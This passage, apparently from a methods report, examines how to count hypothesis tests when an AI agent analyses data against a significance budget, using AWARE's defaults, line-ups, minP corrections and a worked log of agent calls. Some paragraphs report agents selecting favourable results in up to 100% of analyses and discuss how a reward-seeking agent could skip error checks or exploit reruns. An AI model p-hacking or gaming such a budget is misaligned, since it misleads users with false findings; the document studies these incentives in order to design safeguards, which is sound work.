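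Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, describes a researcher who notices a striking pattern among men but not women and tests only that pattern. A critic lists the other comparisons that were available. The researcher replies that they ran only one comparison, so they can't have p-hacked. Gelman answers that the number of comparisons performed isn't enough to decide this if the data affected which one was chosen.

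Tests that nobody ran count because a false positive rate describes what happens over many repetitions of the study. In some repetitions the striking pattern would have appeared among women, and the researcher would have tested women instead. A researcher who always tests whichever sex looks more interesting gets a false positive in $1-0.95^2$, or 9.75%, of studies with no real effects, even though each study contains only one test. Gelman applies the same reasoning to data processing, such as deciding which records to exclude, and sees little difference between those choices and the choice of analysis.

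Hullman and Gelman (2020), in *Interactive analysis needs theories of inference*, describe exploratory and confirmatory analysis as both checking data against a model, which is a reason to treat plots and tests alike. Someone who finds the gap in a box plot surprising must be comparing it, at least roughly, with the gap they would expect if training did nothing. A t-test makes that comparison with an explicit model and quantifies the result.

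Some looks at the data involve no such comparison. Pu and Kay, in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, separate views that support a general conclusion from views that only retrieve something, as when a person with no theory about the housing market filters listings to find a house. They also report Hullman and Heer's objection that analysts may look at charts simply to get to know their data, or may reason in Bayesian terms, using prior knowledge instead of a significance threshold. Pu and Kay accept that correcting for multiple tests is the wrong approach for an analyst who wants good estimates or predictions, and recommend pulling noisy estimates towards a cautious value instead. But an agent with a significance budget has to deliver significance tests, so in its case the objection mainly shows that some views should be exempt.

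### AWARE's default hypotheses

Zhao and colleagues turned the argument into a counting rule. Their system, AWARE, is a tool for exploring data through linked charts, and it attaches a null hypothesis to a chart according to three defaults:

- A chart of the whole data set, with no filter, is not a hypothesis.
- A chart with a filter is a hypothesis. Its null is that the filtered records have the same distribution as the whole data set.
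- Two charts side by side with opposite filters, such as high earners and everyone else, test whether the two groups differ. This hypothesis replaces the one from the earlier filtered chart.

The user can change or delete any of the defaults, which come from two studies in which Zhao and colleagues watched more than 50 people explore data. Participants in a think-aloud study treated even slight visual differences as insights and mostly chose their next step based on earlier insights.

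A chart that shows nothing interesting can also count as a test. If an analyst sees no salary difference between men and women and therefore looks at married people next, Zhao and colleagues would usually count the first chart as a test, because it led to the second. They would exempt it only if the analyst drew no conclusion from it and it did not influence what came next.

In their census example, an analyst called Eve makes six moves.

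| Step | What Eve looks at | Default hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gender of everyone | None |
| B | Gender of people earning over $50,000 | Gender split differs from that of the whole data set |
| C | The same, next to people earning less | Gender split differs between the two groups (replaces B) |
| D | Marital status of people with PhDs | Differs from that of the whole data set |
| E | Salaries of unmarried people with PhDs | Differ from those of the whole data set |
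| F | Ages of unmarried people with PhDs, high earners next to the rest | Eve replaces the default with a t-test of average age |

Only step F is a formal test. If Eve deletes the hypotheses from steps D and E as stepping stones, two remain, and with no real effects the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^2$, or about 0.098. If she keeps them, four remain and the chance is 0.185. Zhao and colleagues allow for four implicit tests besides the t-test, which would make five in all and a chance of 0.226, but their defaults leave only three.

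A plot has no p-value, so AWARE also calculates one in the background, usually with a chi-squared test of the default hypothesis. It enters this p-value into a form of alpha-investing, so a chart can either increase or decrease the budget for later tests.

The weak point is the user's right to delete entries from the list. Only Eve can know whether step D steered her towards step F, and she also benefits from a shorter list.

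### How often visual findings are false

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often the patterns people find in charts are real. Zgraggen's doctoral thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), includes the study and describes it in detail. The 28 participants were university students who had taken at least introductory statistics. Each received a new artificial data set about shoppers or sleep, with 300 or 1,000 records. They had up to 15 minutes to explore it with a chart-building tool and write down "any reliable observations". The program that generated the data made certain pairs of attributes related and left the others independent, so the researchers could mark each observation true or false.

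Over 60% of the observations were false. Among those that claimed an effect, such as a correlation between age and spending, the average participant was wrong 74% of the time. These rates were high partly because the study was designed so that only about a tenth of the possible pairs of attributes were related, and a person who looks mostly at unrelated pairs will find mostly spurious patterns.

The researchers then converted all 155 observations into formal tests. They and each participant also watched the recordings, overlaid with eye-tracking data, to find comparisons that the participant had made but not written down. They found 620, four for every observation reported. The table shows the results for the 155 reported observations under each of three checks, all of which used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 5% target.

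| How the observations were checked | Average accuracy | Average false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| No test, participant's judgement only | 37.5% | 73.8% |
| Tests on the same data, correcting for reported observations | 92.4% | 11.0% |
| Tests on the same data, correcting for unreported comparisons too | 96.9% | 6.2% |
| Tests on new data | 96.0% | 4.6% |

Counting every visual comparison did about as well as collecting a second data set, which is the best evidence that these comparisons belong in the count. But most of the improvement came from running formal tests at all. The procedure in the table's second row, which is roughly what a narrow rule would require, had already cut the false discovery rate from 74% to 11%. With 28 participants, the standard errors of the 11.0% and 6.2% figures are about 4.5 and 3 percentage points, so the extra benefit of counting the unreported comparisons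 is uncertain.

Working out which hypothesis a participant had tested by looking at the data also took evidence that an agent's log lacks. One participant wrote that people aged 30 to 35 made the most purchases per month, which sounds like a ranking of age groups. The eye-tracking and her commentary showed that she had compared the ages of heavy buyers with the ages of all customers. An agent's log lists every view the agent requested, so an auditor doesn't need video to find them, but it doesn't record which numbers the agent compared. Zgraggen expects that simple defaults would often generate the wrong hypotheses.

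*Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) questions how far the 60% figure generalises. The participants had no incentive to be careful and their charts did not show uncertainty, so they may have tried to report as much as possible. The paper cites a study by Battle and Heer in which people answered focused questions with a charting tool and made errors at most 25% of the time.

In their own experiment, participants saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at once, one per sales region, each with the profits of 20 of the region's 200 stores. They had to decide which regions made a profit on average, and were paid according to the quality of their decisions. People who saw confidence intervals or probability curves did better than testing each region without correction, but worse than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. People who saw only the individual data points did worse than uncorrected testing.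 Good displays of uncertainty therefore make people more careful, but not enough to replace a correction. Call 5 shows only averages, with no display of uncertainty.

### Giving a plot a real p-value

AWARE gives a plot a p-value by running a conventional test behind it. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, make the viewer part of the test. The plot takes the place of the test statistic, and the person looking at it takes the place of the calculation. Their method is the "line-up", after the police procedure in which a witness tries to pick the suspect out of a row of similar people. With the 20 panels that Meyer, in *Visual Inference with R*, uses to explain it, a line-up for call 6 would work as follows:

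1. State the null hypothesis, that training has no effect on earnings.
2. Shuffle the labels "trained" and "untrained" among the participants at each site, and draw the box plot from the shuffled data. Do this 19 times.
3. Put the real box plot at a random position among the 19 decoys.
4. Ask a viewer who has not seen the data to pick the plot that stands out.

If training does nothing, the real labels are equivalent to one more random shuffle. The viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, no matter which feature the viewer notices, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05. The method's main attraction for exploratory work is that no one has to specify in advance what kind of pattern counts. In *Map Line-ups*, Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2014) invite readers to find the real map of Texas cancer deaths among six, and describe success as formal statistical evidence. That evidence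 would be weak, because a guess succeeds one time in six.

The smallest p-value a line-up can produce is one divided by the number of plots, so line-ups are awkward to combine with a budget. A Bonferroni threshold for 12 tests would require 240 plots. The first LORD threshold under Sargsyan's settings, 0.00027, would require about 3,700.

By call 6, the agent has read the average earnings of both arms and could recognise the real plot by its gap, so the viewer would have to be a second model that has not seen the log. A line-up of earnings plots also doesn't account for the agent's choice of earnings from 18 outcomes. To cover that choice, the harness could make a line-up of the whole table from call 5. It would create 19 decoy tables, each time shuffling the participants' arm labels and recalculating all 36 averages, then ask the viewer which of the 20 tables has the most striking gap in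 any outcome. Each decoy also has 18 chances to show a large gap, so a correct pick would be valid evidence of an effect on at least one outcome. Keeping each participant's outcomes together during the shuffle would also preserve the correlations between them.

Buja and colleagues also suggest a warm-up, named after the Rorschach inkblot test. The viewer first looks at plots of pure noise to learn how much apparent structure chance can produce.

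### Whether agents act on what they see

The studies of AWARE and of visual findings involved people. A language model has every output in its context, but an output may not change what the model does next.

The most direct experiment found that exploratory results had little influence on the agents. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied AIDE and ML-Master, two open-source agents that enter prediction contests by writing and improving many candidate programs. Both ran on GPT-5-mini, in nine contests with tabular data. The researchers ran a deliberately misleading exploratory analysis and inserted its results into the agents' context as if they were notes from earlier work. If the agents used such results, their predictions should have become worse, but the effects on their scores were inconsistent and not statistically significant.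 According to a classification of the logs by a second model, GPT-5, AIDE acknowledged the false analysis in 21% of cases and let it affect the choice of input variables in 5%.

This counts against assuming that every look at the data influences an agent, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that analyse data to answer a scientific question. The contest agents' standard prompts tell them to avoid exploratory analysis at every stage, so ignoring it was close to following instructions. They also receive a validation score for each working program, which is a better guide to winning a contest than a list of correlations. An agent estimating the effects of job training has no such score, and the table of averages by arm is the most relevant thing it can look at.

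The false analysis may also have been easy to dismiss. The example Au and colleagues print describes correlations among columns such as "p_days" and "p_outcome". If the same text was used in a contest about wine quality, the agent was right to ignore it. GPT-5 could detect influence only if it left a trace in the log. The experiment also measured how the agent chose input variables, not how it chose which finding to report.

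Evidence from data analysis suggests the opposite. In Miao and colleagues' experiment on agents with opposing beliefs about immigration, the two camps diverged only once the agents had results to react to. The logs record two agents that got nearly identical, slightly negative estimates from a simple regression. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The other agent attributed them to differences between countries and decided to compare each country only with itself. The camps also reached opposing conclusions on data the researchers had shuffled to remove any real relationship, although the gap was smaller (0.008, compared with 0.020 on the real data).

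These agents chose their next analysis based on earlier results, but the experiment doesn't cleanly test whether plots and tables affect that choice in the same way. Each agent had an assigned belief and was reacting to fitted models, most of which a narrow rule would already count as hypothesis tests.

The amount of steering also seems to depend heavily on the task. Gunsilius and colleagues found that leading agents selected favourable results in up to 100% of their analyses in one setting and refused to do so in another. An agent can also react too little to what it sees. In an example from Miao and colleagues' work on Fisher-R1, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme outliers but still fitted a linear regression and reported a highly significant association that the outliers had produced. A rank-based test found no significant association. Looking for outliers was the only sensible step the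 agent took, and it should have changed the analysis. Counting that look as a test would have penalised the agent for taking it.

Steering doesn't have to be common to matter. Suppose an agent tests the largest gap in call 5 in a fraction $q$ of its runs and otherwise tests an outcome it fixed in advance. With independent outcomes and no real effects, its false positive rate is

$$0.05\,(1-q)+0.60\,q .$$

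The false analysis affected AIDE's choice of variables in 5% of cases, and at that share ($q=0.05$) the false-positive rate is 7.8%. At $q=0.09$ it reaches 10%, twice the nominal level. The contest figure can't simply be applied to job-training data, but the calculation shows that finding no effect on an agent's choices in 19 runs out of 20 would not justify leaving its looks at the data out of the count of tests.

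### The worked log under AWARE's defaults

AWARE's defaults are for charts with filters, so applying them to an agent's code takes some interpretation. A table or plot that splits the data by arm is equivalent to two charts with opposite filters, and each variable in it gives one comparison. A formal test can replace the default hypothesis for the same comparison, as Eve's t-test did. Zhao and colleagues give no default for replacing one formal test with another, so each of the later regressions adds to the count.

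| Call | Treatment under the defaults | Hypotheses added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Codebook, missing values and pooled histogram, all unfiltered | 0 |
| 4 | Arms compared on age and education | 2 |
| 5 | Arms compared on 18 outcomes | 18 |
| 6 | Arms compared on earnings again, replacing one comparison from call 5 | 0 |
| 7 | Formal test of that comparison, replacing the default from call 6 | 0 |
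| 8 | Formal test among women, a new filter | 1 |
| 9 to 12 | Four more formal tests among women | 4 |

The total is 25, compared with six under the most natural reading of the narrow rule. The Bonferroni threshold for call 11, the t-test of earnings among women, falls from 0.0083 to 0.002. Under LORD, with the same settings as before and no earlier findings, call 11 is 24th and its threshold is about 0.0000086. If each call could add at most one hypothesis, the count would be eight (calls 4, 5 and 7 to 12), and the thresholds for call 11 would be 0.0063 under Bonferroni and 0.000027 under LORD. Most of the difference comes from call 5.

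AWARE's defaults handle some of these calls badly. Call 4 adds two hypotheses although it shows no outcomes. Because the trial assigned training at random, any difference in age or education between the arms is due to chance. A user could delete both hypotheses, but an automatic count would keep them and make every later test harder to pass. The defaults are also easy to get around, even by accident. If the agent replaced call 5 with a list of the correlations between treatment and each of the 18 outcomes, the defaults would add no hypotheses, because the call would contain no filter or pair of charts, even though the list would still show the agent which outcome to test.

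## How many tests one call contains, and what overcharging costs

One tool call can list 18 correlations, each of which is a comparison. Calls 9 to 12 of the worked log all concern a single comparison, the effect of training on women's earnings. A rule that charges one test per call therefore undercharges for the list and overcharges for the reruns.

### Many comparisons in one call

A correlation matrix is a table showing how closely each pair of variables moves together. With 20 variables, it holds $20\times19/2=190$ different correlations. If none of the variables are related, nine or ten of these will still have p-values below 0.05 on average. Even if the table omits p-values, an agent can pick out the significant correlations by their size, because with 2,000 participants any correlation larger than about 0.044 in either direction is significant.

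A loop can run many tests that don't appear in the call's output. Suppose the agent's code runs 1,000 tests and prints only the smallest p-value. If the tests are independent and there are no real effects, that p-value is below 0.0007 half the time. The call should count as 1,000 tests because the code selected the printed result from that many. An auditor who searches the code for test functions will find only one, on the line inside the loop, so the harness has to count how often that line runs.

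Regression tables can make a call seem to contain more tests than it does. If call 7 includes six covariates, it prints seven p-values, but only one concerns training. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, call it absurd to correct for every coefficient, as if age and sex were likely to have effects like those of the exposure under study. Their point holds when the question is about one treatment, but if the user had asked which characteristics predict earnings, every row would count as a test because each could be a finding. Even when the question is only about training, rows that combine training with a site or an age group count, because each one tests whether training works differently for that subgroup.

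An agent makes a comparison when it calculates an outcome for a subgroup, not when it only filters the data to select that subgroup. One line of code can calculate outcomes for many subgroups. Four sites, two sexes and three age bands can be combined into 59 subgroups, so a loop over all of them and all 18 outcomes makes 1,062 comparisons.

### Corrections within a view and between views

*Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes within-view from between-view multiple comparisons. Within-view comparisons are the patterns that one plot or table shows at once, while between-view comparisons arise when the analyst looks at one display after another. An earlier paper by the same group, *Significance of Patterns in Data Visualisations* (2019), gives a separate correction for each.

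The within-view correction is called minP. For call 5, the table of outcome means by arm, it would work like this:

1. Shuffle the arm labels as for a line-up, calculate a p-value for each of the 18 gaps, and keep the smallest.
2. Repeat this several thousand times.
3. For each outcome, report the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value was at or below the outcome's real one.

This correction allows for correlations between the outcomes, as a line-up of whole tables does, and it can change a conclusion. Savvides and colleagues noticed a steep rise in carbon monoxide between 7 and 9 one morning. When they compared it with the same hours on other working days, the rise had a p-value of 0.03. After they allowed for every other two-hour interval in which a rise could have caught their attention, the p-value rose to 0.67.

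The between-view correction multiplies the p-values in view number $t$ by $2^t$. Javanmard and Montanari note that this halving scheme has low power. If the harness numbers the views from call 5 onwards, call 11 is the seventh view, and its threshold at an overall 5% level is 0.0004. If every call counts as a view, including the codebook, call 11 is the eleventh and its threshold is 0.000024.

The framework requires the analyst to choose what to measure before seeing the view, unless there is separate data for testing. This is easy for a table, because the agent's code specifies the 18 gaps before any output appears. A box plot is harder, because the agent might react to the medians, the spread or a few extreme values.

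Particle physicists make both corrections by simulation. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes a general search called MUSiC, which scans hundreds of types of collision for unexpected excesses. The physicists first calculate how often chance would produce an excess as large as the observed one somewhere in the same distribution, and then how often it would produce a result that extreme in at least one of the distributions. This is less severe than halving, but it requires a list of views fixed in advance. An agent can't provide that list if it chooses each view after seeing the last one.

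### Several calls that are nearly one test

The table gives the chance that at least one of two tests is significant at 0.05 when no effect is real, and shows how much that chance falls when the tests overlap. The first two correlations are assumptions. The third follows from about half the participants being women.

| Pair of tests | Correlation between the test statistics | Chance of at least one false positive |
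|---|---|---|
| Same estimate, different standard errors (calls 10 and 12) | 0.99 | 5.7% |
| Earnings and log earnings (calls 9 and 10) | 0.90 | 7.0% |
| Everyone and women only (calls 7 and 9) | 0.71 | 8.3% |
| Two unrelated outcomes | 0 | 9.8% |

Changing the standard errors matters only for a result close to the threshold, where it might move a p-value from 0.052 to 0.048. Taking logs of earnings alters the test more than it seems to, because zero has no logarithm and the agent must either drop people without earnings or add a constant to everyone's. Nested subgroups are the least redundant of the three. An agent that has seen the results for everyone and for women can also work out the result for men, so two calls reveal three comparisons.

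In practice, researchers sometimes count each near-duplicate as a full test. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a preregistered study of code written by AI agents, corrects 42 exploratory tests as one family with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Thirty of the 42 are refits of earlier statistical models. The paper pools results from three language models in this family on the grounds that a family should count the paper's exploratory claims rather than the rows of any one fit.

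Counting duplicates in full is usually the cautious choice, but not when the budget controls the false discovery rate. Suppose an agent finds one real effect, confirms it with 18 slightly different regressions, and also reports one false positive. The false positive is 5% of its 20 findings but half of its two distinct ones. LORD makes this worse by adding to the budget after each significant rerun, and the agent can then use the increase on weaker hypotheses. Savvides and colleagues address this by adding each finding to the null hypothesis for later views, so that rerunning a known finding adds nothing to the budget. In a sample of 90 people from census data, marriage was associated with high income, with a corrected p-value of 0.001. Once they had built that association into the null, its p-value became 1 and no other factor was significant.

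### The effective number of tests

Several fields replace the raw count with an effective number of tests, roughly the number of independent tests that would carry the same risk of a false positive. Geneticists do this because people tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so tests of those variants overlap. *Exome-wide association analysis reveals novel coding sequence variants associated with lipid traits* reports 262,684 tests of variants against four blood lipid measures. The four measures counted as 3.41 and the variants as 54,463, for a total of 185,719 effective tests, which raised the significance threshold from $1.90\times10^{-7}$ to $2.69\times10^{-7}$.

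The usual calculation starts from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the total variation lies along each of a set of uncorrelated directions. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* (Cinar and Viechtbauer, 2022) reviews four formulas. With $k$ tests, all four give 1 if the tests are identical. If the tests are unrelated, three give $k$ and the fourth can give slightly less. The formulas give different results when the tests are partly correlated.

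Call 5 can serve as an example. Suppose the six-month and twelve-month versions of each outcome have a correlation of 0.7, and different outcomes are unrelated. Nine of the 18 eigenvalues are then 1.7 and nine are 0.3. One of the four formulas gives

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i}=\frac{\left(9\sqrt{1.7}+9\sqrt{0.3}\right)^2}{18}\approx15.4 ,$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. This is close to the truth. The actual chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 54%, the same as for 15.3 independent tests. The other three formulas give between 17.5 and 18.

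Cruder methods give much lower counts. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* counts the directions needed to explain 90% of the variation, which would give 12 here. Its stated reason is that Bonferroni assumes independent tests. Cinar and Viechtbauer point out that that belief is a common mistake, since dependence only makes Bonferroni conservative.

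In finance, a researcher may run thousands of backtests, which simulate how an investment strategy would have performed in the past, before presenting the best. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe investment divided by how much that return varies. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct it for the number of trials. But many trials are variations on one strategy, so López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, group trials with similar returns into clusters and count the clusters. If 100 backtests form ten clusters, the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone falls from about 2.5 standard deviations above zero to about 1.6.

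López de Prado and Lewis tested their algorithm on simulated data with a known number of clusters, and it usually found the right number. But a cluster still offers several chances of a lucky result, and counting it as one test ignores them. The table shows what would happen in the example if the algorithm put the two versions of each outcome in one cluster.

| How to count the 18 outcomes | Count | Threshold for each test | Actual chance of any false positive |
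|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome | 18 | 0.0028 | 4.5% |
| The eigenvalue formula above | 15.4 | 0.0032 | 5.2% |
| Directions explaining 90% of the variation | 12 | 0.0042 | 6.6% |
| Clusters | 9 | 0.0056 | 8.7% |

Even with fairly strong correlations, the accurate method barely relaxes the threshold, and the methods that relax it more exceed the 5% target. An agent's harness has the raw data and can shuffle it, so minP would give the right answer without a formula. Shuffling is slow for a million genetic variants but quick for 18 outcomes.

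The effective number also depends on the threshold, because correlated tests overlap less at extreme values. In the example, it rises from 15.3 at a threshold of 0.05 to about 16.5 at 0.0028. Physicists see the same effect when they search a range of possible masses for a new particle. Their trial factor is the p-value for an excess anywhere in the range divided by the p-value for an excess at the mass where it appeared. For the Higgs boson, one of the two experiments that found it reported $1.7\times10^{-7}$ for the whole range and $1.7\times10^{-9}$ at the observed mass, so the trial factor was about 100. Grosso and colleagues approximate the trial factor as $1+\mathcal{N}\sqrt{\pi/2}\,Z$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the effective number of separate search regions and $Z$ is the size of the excess in standard deviations. In one of their examples, $\mathcal{N}$ is 5.58, so the trial factor is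 about 22 for an excess of three standard deviations and 36 for five. A charge that the harness fixes before seeing the result can therefore only approximate the right correction.

### A rerun after a bug fix

Call 8 of the worked log printed a p-value from faulty code, and call 9 corrected it. The argument for charging the two calls as one test is that the first p-value came from a test nobody meant to run. For instance, if the code had read −99, which marks a missing value, as someone's earnings, a careful analyst would fix the error whatever the result.

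An agent that checks its code only after disappointing results gets an extra attempt, so the narrow rule can't simply exempt call 8. Training was assigned at random, so if it has no effect, it is unrelated even to miscoded earnings, and the faulty test still has a 5% chance of a false positive. The agent's overall chance of a false positive is then 7.0% if the faulty and corrected statistics have a correlation of 0.9, and 9.1% if the correlation is 0.5. The chance is 5% for an agent that checks its code equally carefully after good and bad results and reports only the corrected version.

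These two agents could leave identical logs. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, describe a similar puzzle. A scientist collects 100 samples, runs one test and gets a statistic of 2.1, which gives a p-value of 0.036. But the scientist had intended to collect another 100 samples if the result wasn't significant. Under that plan, the statistic has to exceed 2.18, so the result isn't significant, even though the second batch was never collected.

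An agent's intentions may be no easier to recover than the scientist's, but the harness can control when checking happens. It could have the agent debug the code on shuffled arm labels first. Corrections made at that stage can't be a response to a disappointing result, because the agent hasn't seen the real one. Having a second model review the code without seeing the output would give much the same protection. Corrections from either process shouldn't count as extra tests. If the agent has already read the real p-value and then looks for a mistake, both calls should count, even though this will sometimes penalise an honest correction. Together they could count as fewer than two full tests (about 1.4 at a correlation of 0.9), but the harness would need both results to estimate that correlation.

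### What overcharging costs

The table shows how extra charges affect a test with 80% power at a threshold of 0.05. The Bonferroni columns show the effect of splitting the budget equally and how much larger the sample would have to be to restore 80% power. The LORD columns use Sargsyan's earlier settings and assume that no previous charge produced a finding.

| Number of charges, including this test | Power under Bonferroni | Sample needed for 80% power | LORD threshold | Power under LORD |
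|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.0 times | 0.00027 | 20% |
| 12 | 47% | 1.8 times | 0.000017 | 7% |
| 40 | about a third | 2.1 times | 0.0000052 | 4% |
| 200 | 19% | 2.6 times | 0.0000010 | 2% |

Under Bonferroni, the first few extra charges reduce power the most. Going from one charge to 12 lowers power by 33 percentage points, while going from 40 to 200 lowers it by about 14. LORD starts with much lower power because it keeps most of its budget as rewards for findings. Starting with a wealth of 0.025, as Sargsyan does in a later case study, makes the thresholds in the table five times as large but leaves smaller rewards. Sargsyan accepts a loss of power in exchange for rigour, but charging for a harmless call reduces power without adding rigour.

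Overcharging also weakens the rewards. Just after a finding, the reward alone gives the next test a threshold of 0.0024, at which the test in the table has 41% power. If the agent first makes ten charged calls that can't produce a finding, such as counts of missing values, the threshold falls to about 0.00016 and power to 17%. The agent would have a better chance of detecting a real effect if it skipped those checks and ran the test immediately.

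This gives an agent that is rewarded for significant results a reason to avoid the checks that catch errors like the one in call 8. If reading documentation such as the codebook counted as testing, the agent would also have less reason to use its easiest source of background knowledge, which can reduce the number of tests it needs. Savvides and colleagues illustrate the value of such knowledge with a simulation in which only one of the candidate patterns is real. With 100 candidates, an analyst who picks at random needs 69 attempts for an even chance of including the real one. An analyst who knows enough to pick correctly 10% of the time, and otherwise guesses, needs seven.

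### Which tests belong in one family

The count so far includes everything the agent compared, but some statisticians and epidemiologists would not correct for most of it. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argues that corrections assume a "universal null hypothesis", that chance is the default explanation for whatever researchers observe. He thinks this assumption describes nature poorly, because variables really are related, and that corrections make scientists miss important leads. Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, objects that corrections make the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests the researcher ran.

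Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that the problem arises even if only some null hypotheses are true, since two true ones are enough to almost double the chance of a false positive. He also rejects the defence that uncorrected tests have more power, because the same argument would justify any lax threshold. If a drug company could win approval with a significant result on any one of five independent outcomes, an ineffective drug would succeed about 23% of the time. Rothman's argument is even weaker for the worked log, where the universal null hypothesis is true by construction.

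Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, takes the narrower position that the family of tests to correct for depends on the claim being made. Suppose a researcher tests whether men and women differ in their attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics. If a difference in any one subject would be enough to claim "a gender difference in attitudes to science", the researcher has three chances to be wrong and must correct for three tests. If the researcher makes a separate claim about each subject, each claim rests on one test with a 5% error rate, and no correction is needed. Rubin says this holds even for millions of separate claims from one data set.

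That is correct for claims fixed in advance. Also testing physics does not make the biology test less reliable. But suppose an agent reads call 5 and reports only the largest gap. The user asked for a compelling finding, and any of the 18 outcomes would have satisfied the request. By Rubin's own rule, the agent is then making an "at least one" claim rather than 18 separate claims, and it needs to correct for all 18. The same applies to the reruns if the agent would have accepted a significant result from any of them.

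Frane is right that a result that passes a Bonferroni correction supports a claim about that particular outcome, because the correction limits the chance of any false rejection even when some of the null hypotheses are false. This contradicts Rubin's further argument that a corrected test supports only the joint claim that some difference exists, without showing where.

An agent could also avoid significance claims and describe the data instead. Savitz and Olshan (1998), in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, favour using hypothesis tests infrequently. But if the agent picks the one outcome whose confidence interval excludes zero and reports that, it still has a multiple-comparisons problem, and Frane notes that intervals need corrections too.

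Even when the claim is agreed, someone must decide whose tests to count. Pawitan and Sjölander discuss a cancer drug trial that compared ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, for a measure of daily functioning, was 0.007, or 0.07 after correction for ten tests. If the researchers gave only that variable to another team, that team could run one test and call the result significant. An agent could accidentally do the same by giving each variable to a separate sub-agent with its own log and budget. Each data set therefore needs a single budget that covers every agent using it.

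The family can also grow too large. Grosso and colleagues note that a student might count only one analysis, the head of a research programme all of its searches, and the director of a laboratory every experiment there. Physicists usually correct for the search range of the analysis they are publishing, and Grosso and colleagues insist that they state that range. Greenland and Hofman think no abstract rule can settle the choice of family, because it depends on the purpose of the study and the harm each kind of error would do. In their view, the Bonferroni correction suits only cases where real effects are very unlikely and false positives are so harmful that power of a few percent is acceptable. Frane agrees that families are partly subjective but denies that they are arbitrary. He doubts that any competent statistician would correct a study's main test for a set of descriptive follow-ups.

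His point about unplanned work poses the biggest problem for a significance budget. If the researcher planned no specific tests, it may be impossible to determine how many they might have run, and correcting for those they did run gives a false sense of security.

### The worked log by comparisons

The final table counts the tests in the worked log again, assuming that each of the five regressions has six covariates. The effective number of tests is calculated from the correlations in the earlier examples, with a correlation of 0.95 between versions of an analysis with and without covariates. It is between 17 and 19 at the thresholds that matter, and the table uses 18. The last column is again for a test that has 80% power at 0.05.

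| What to count | Count | Bonferroni threshold for call 11 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison and every coefficient | 57 | 0.0009 | 30% |
| Every comparison of the arms on an outcome | 25 | 0.0020 | 39% |
| Distinct comparisons, ignoring reruns | 19 | 0.0026 | 42% |
| Effective number of tests | about 18 | 0.0028 | 42% |
| Tests of women's earnings only (calls 8 to 12) | 5 | 0.0100 | 59% |

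The count of 25 matches the total under AWARE's defaults only by coincidence. This count leaves out the two comparisons of age and education in call 4 and includes the repeated looks at earnings in calls 6 and 7. Under LORD, call 11 would again be the 24th test, with about 5% power.

Under Bonferroni, how we count the bug fix, the logarithm and the new standard errors makes little difference here, since counting every rerun as a full test lowers power by about three percentage points. Whether the family includes the 18 outcomes in call 5 matters far more. The user asked for any compelling finding, so the smallest count is too low. It would be right if the user had asked about women's earnings before the agent opened the data.

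## Charging only calls that reveal the outcome

Call 3 of the worked log draws a histogram of everyone's earnings, which contains outcome data but can't show whether training works because it doesn't separate the two arms. Call 4 separates them but shows only age and education. A budget could exempt both calls and charge only calls whose output depends on the relation under study, in this log the one between arm and outcome.

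The exemption has a mathematical basis. If training has no effect on anyone, each participant would have had the same outcomes in the other arm, so the pooled outcomes carry no information about who got the training. The p-value of a permutation test, which shuffles the arm labels, therefore satisfies

$$P(p\le t\mid X,Y)\le t ,$$

where $X$ is everything known about the participants before the training and $Y$ is all their outcomes, without the arm labels. Free looks under the narrow rule broke a condition of this kind. Here the agent can study pooled earnings for as long as it likes, then take logs or switch to employment, and the p-value of its next test is still valid. (A t-test isn't exactly a permutation test, but with 2,000 participants the two nearly agree.)

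| Call | Uses outcomes | Uses arm | Charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Codebook | No | No | No |
| 2. Missing-value counts | Only whether they are present | No | No |
| 3. Pooled histogram of earnings | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Age and education by arm | No | Yes | No |
| 5 to 12. Means by arm, box plot, regressions, t-test | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With one charge for each of the eight calls, the threshold for call 11 is 0.0063 under Bonferroni and 0.000027 under LORD. Counting comparisons instead of calls still gives 25, because calls 5 to 12 include every comparison of the arms on an outcome. The criterion determines which calls to charge but not how much to charge for each.

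The rule also corrects two faults in AWARE's defaults, which charged for the balance table in call 4 and would have missed a list of correlations between treatment and the 18 outcomes. But it needs a defined question. If the user had asked which characteristics predict earnings, a plot of earnings against education would reveal an answer, so the rule would charge for it. If the user had asked for anything interesting in a data set with no treatment, the rule would charge for almost every display of two variables.

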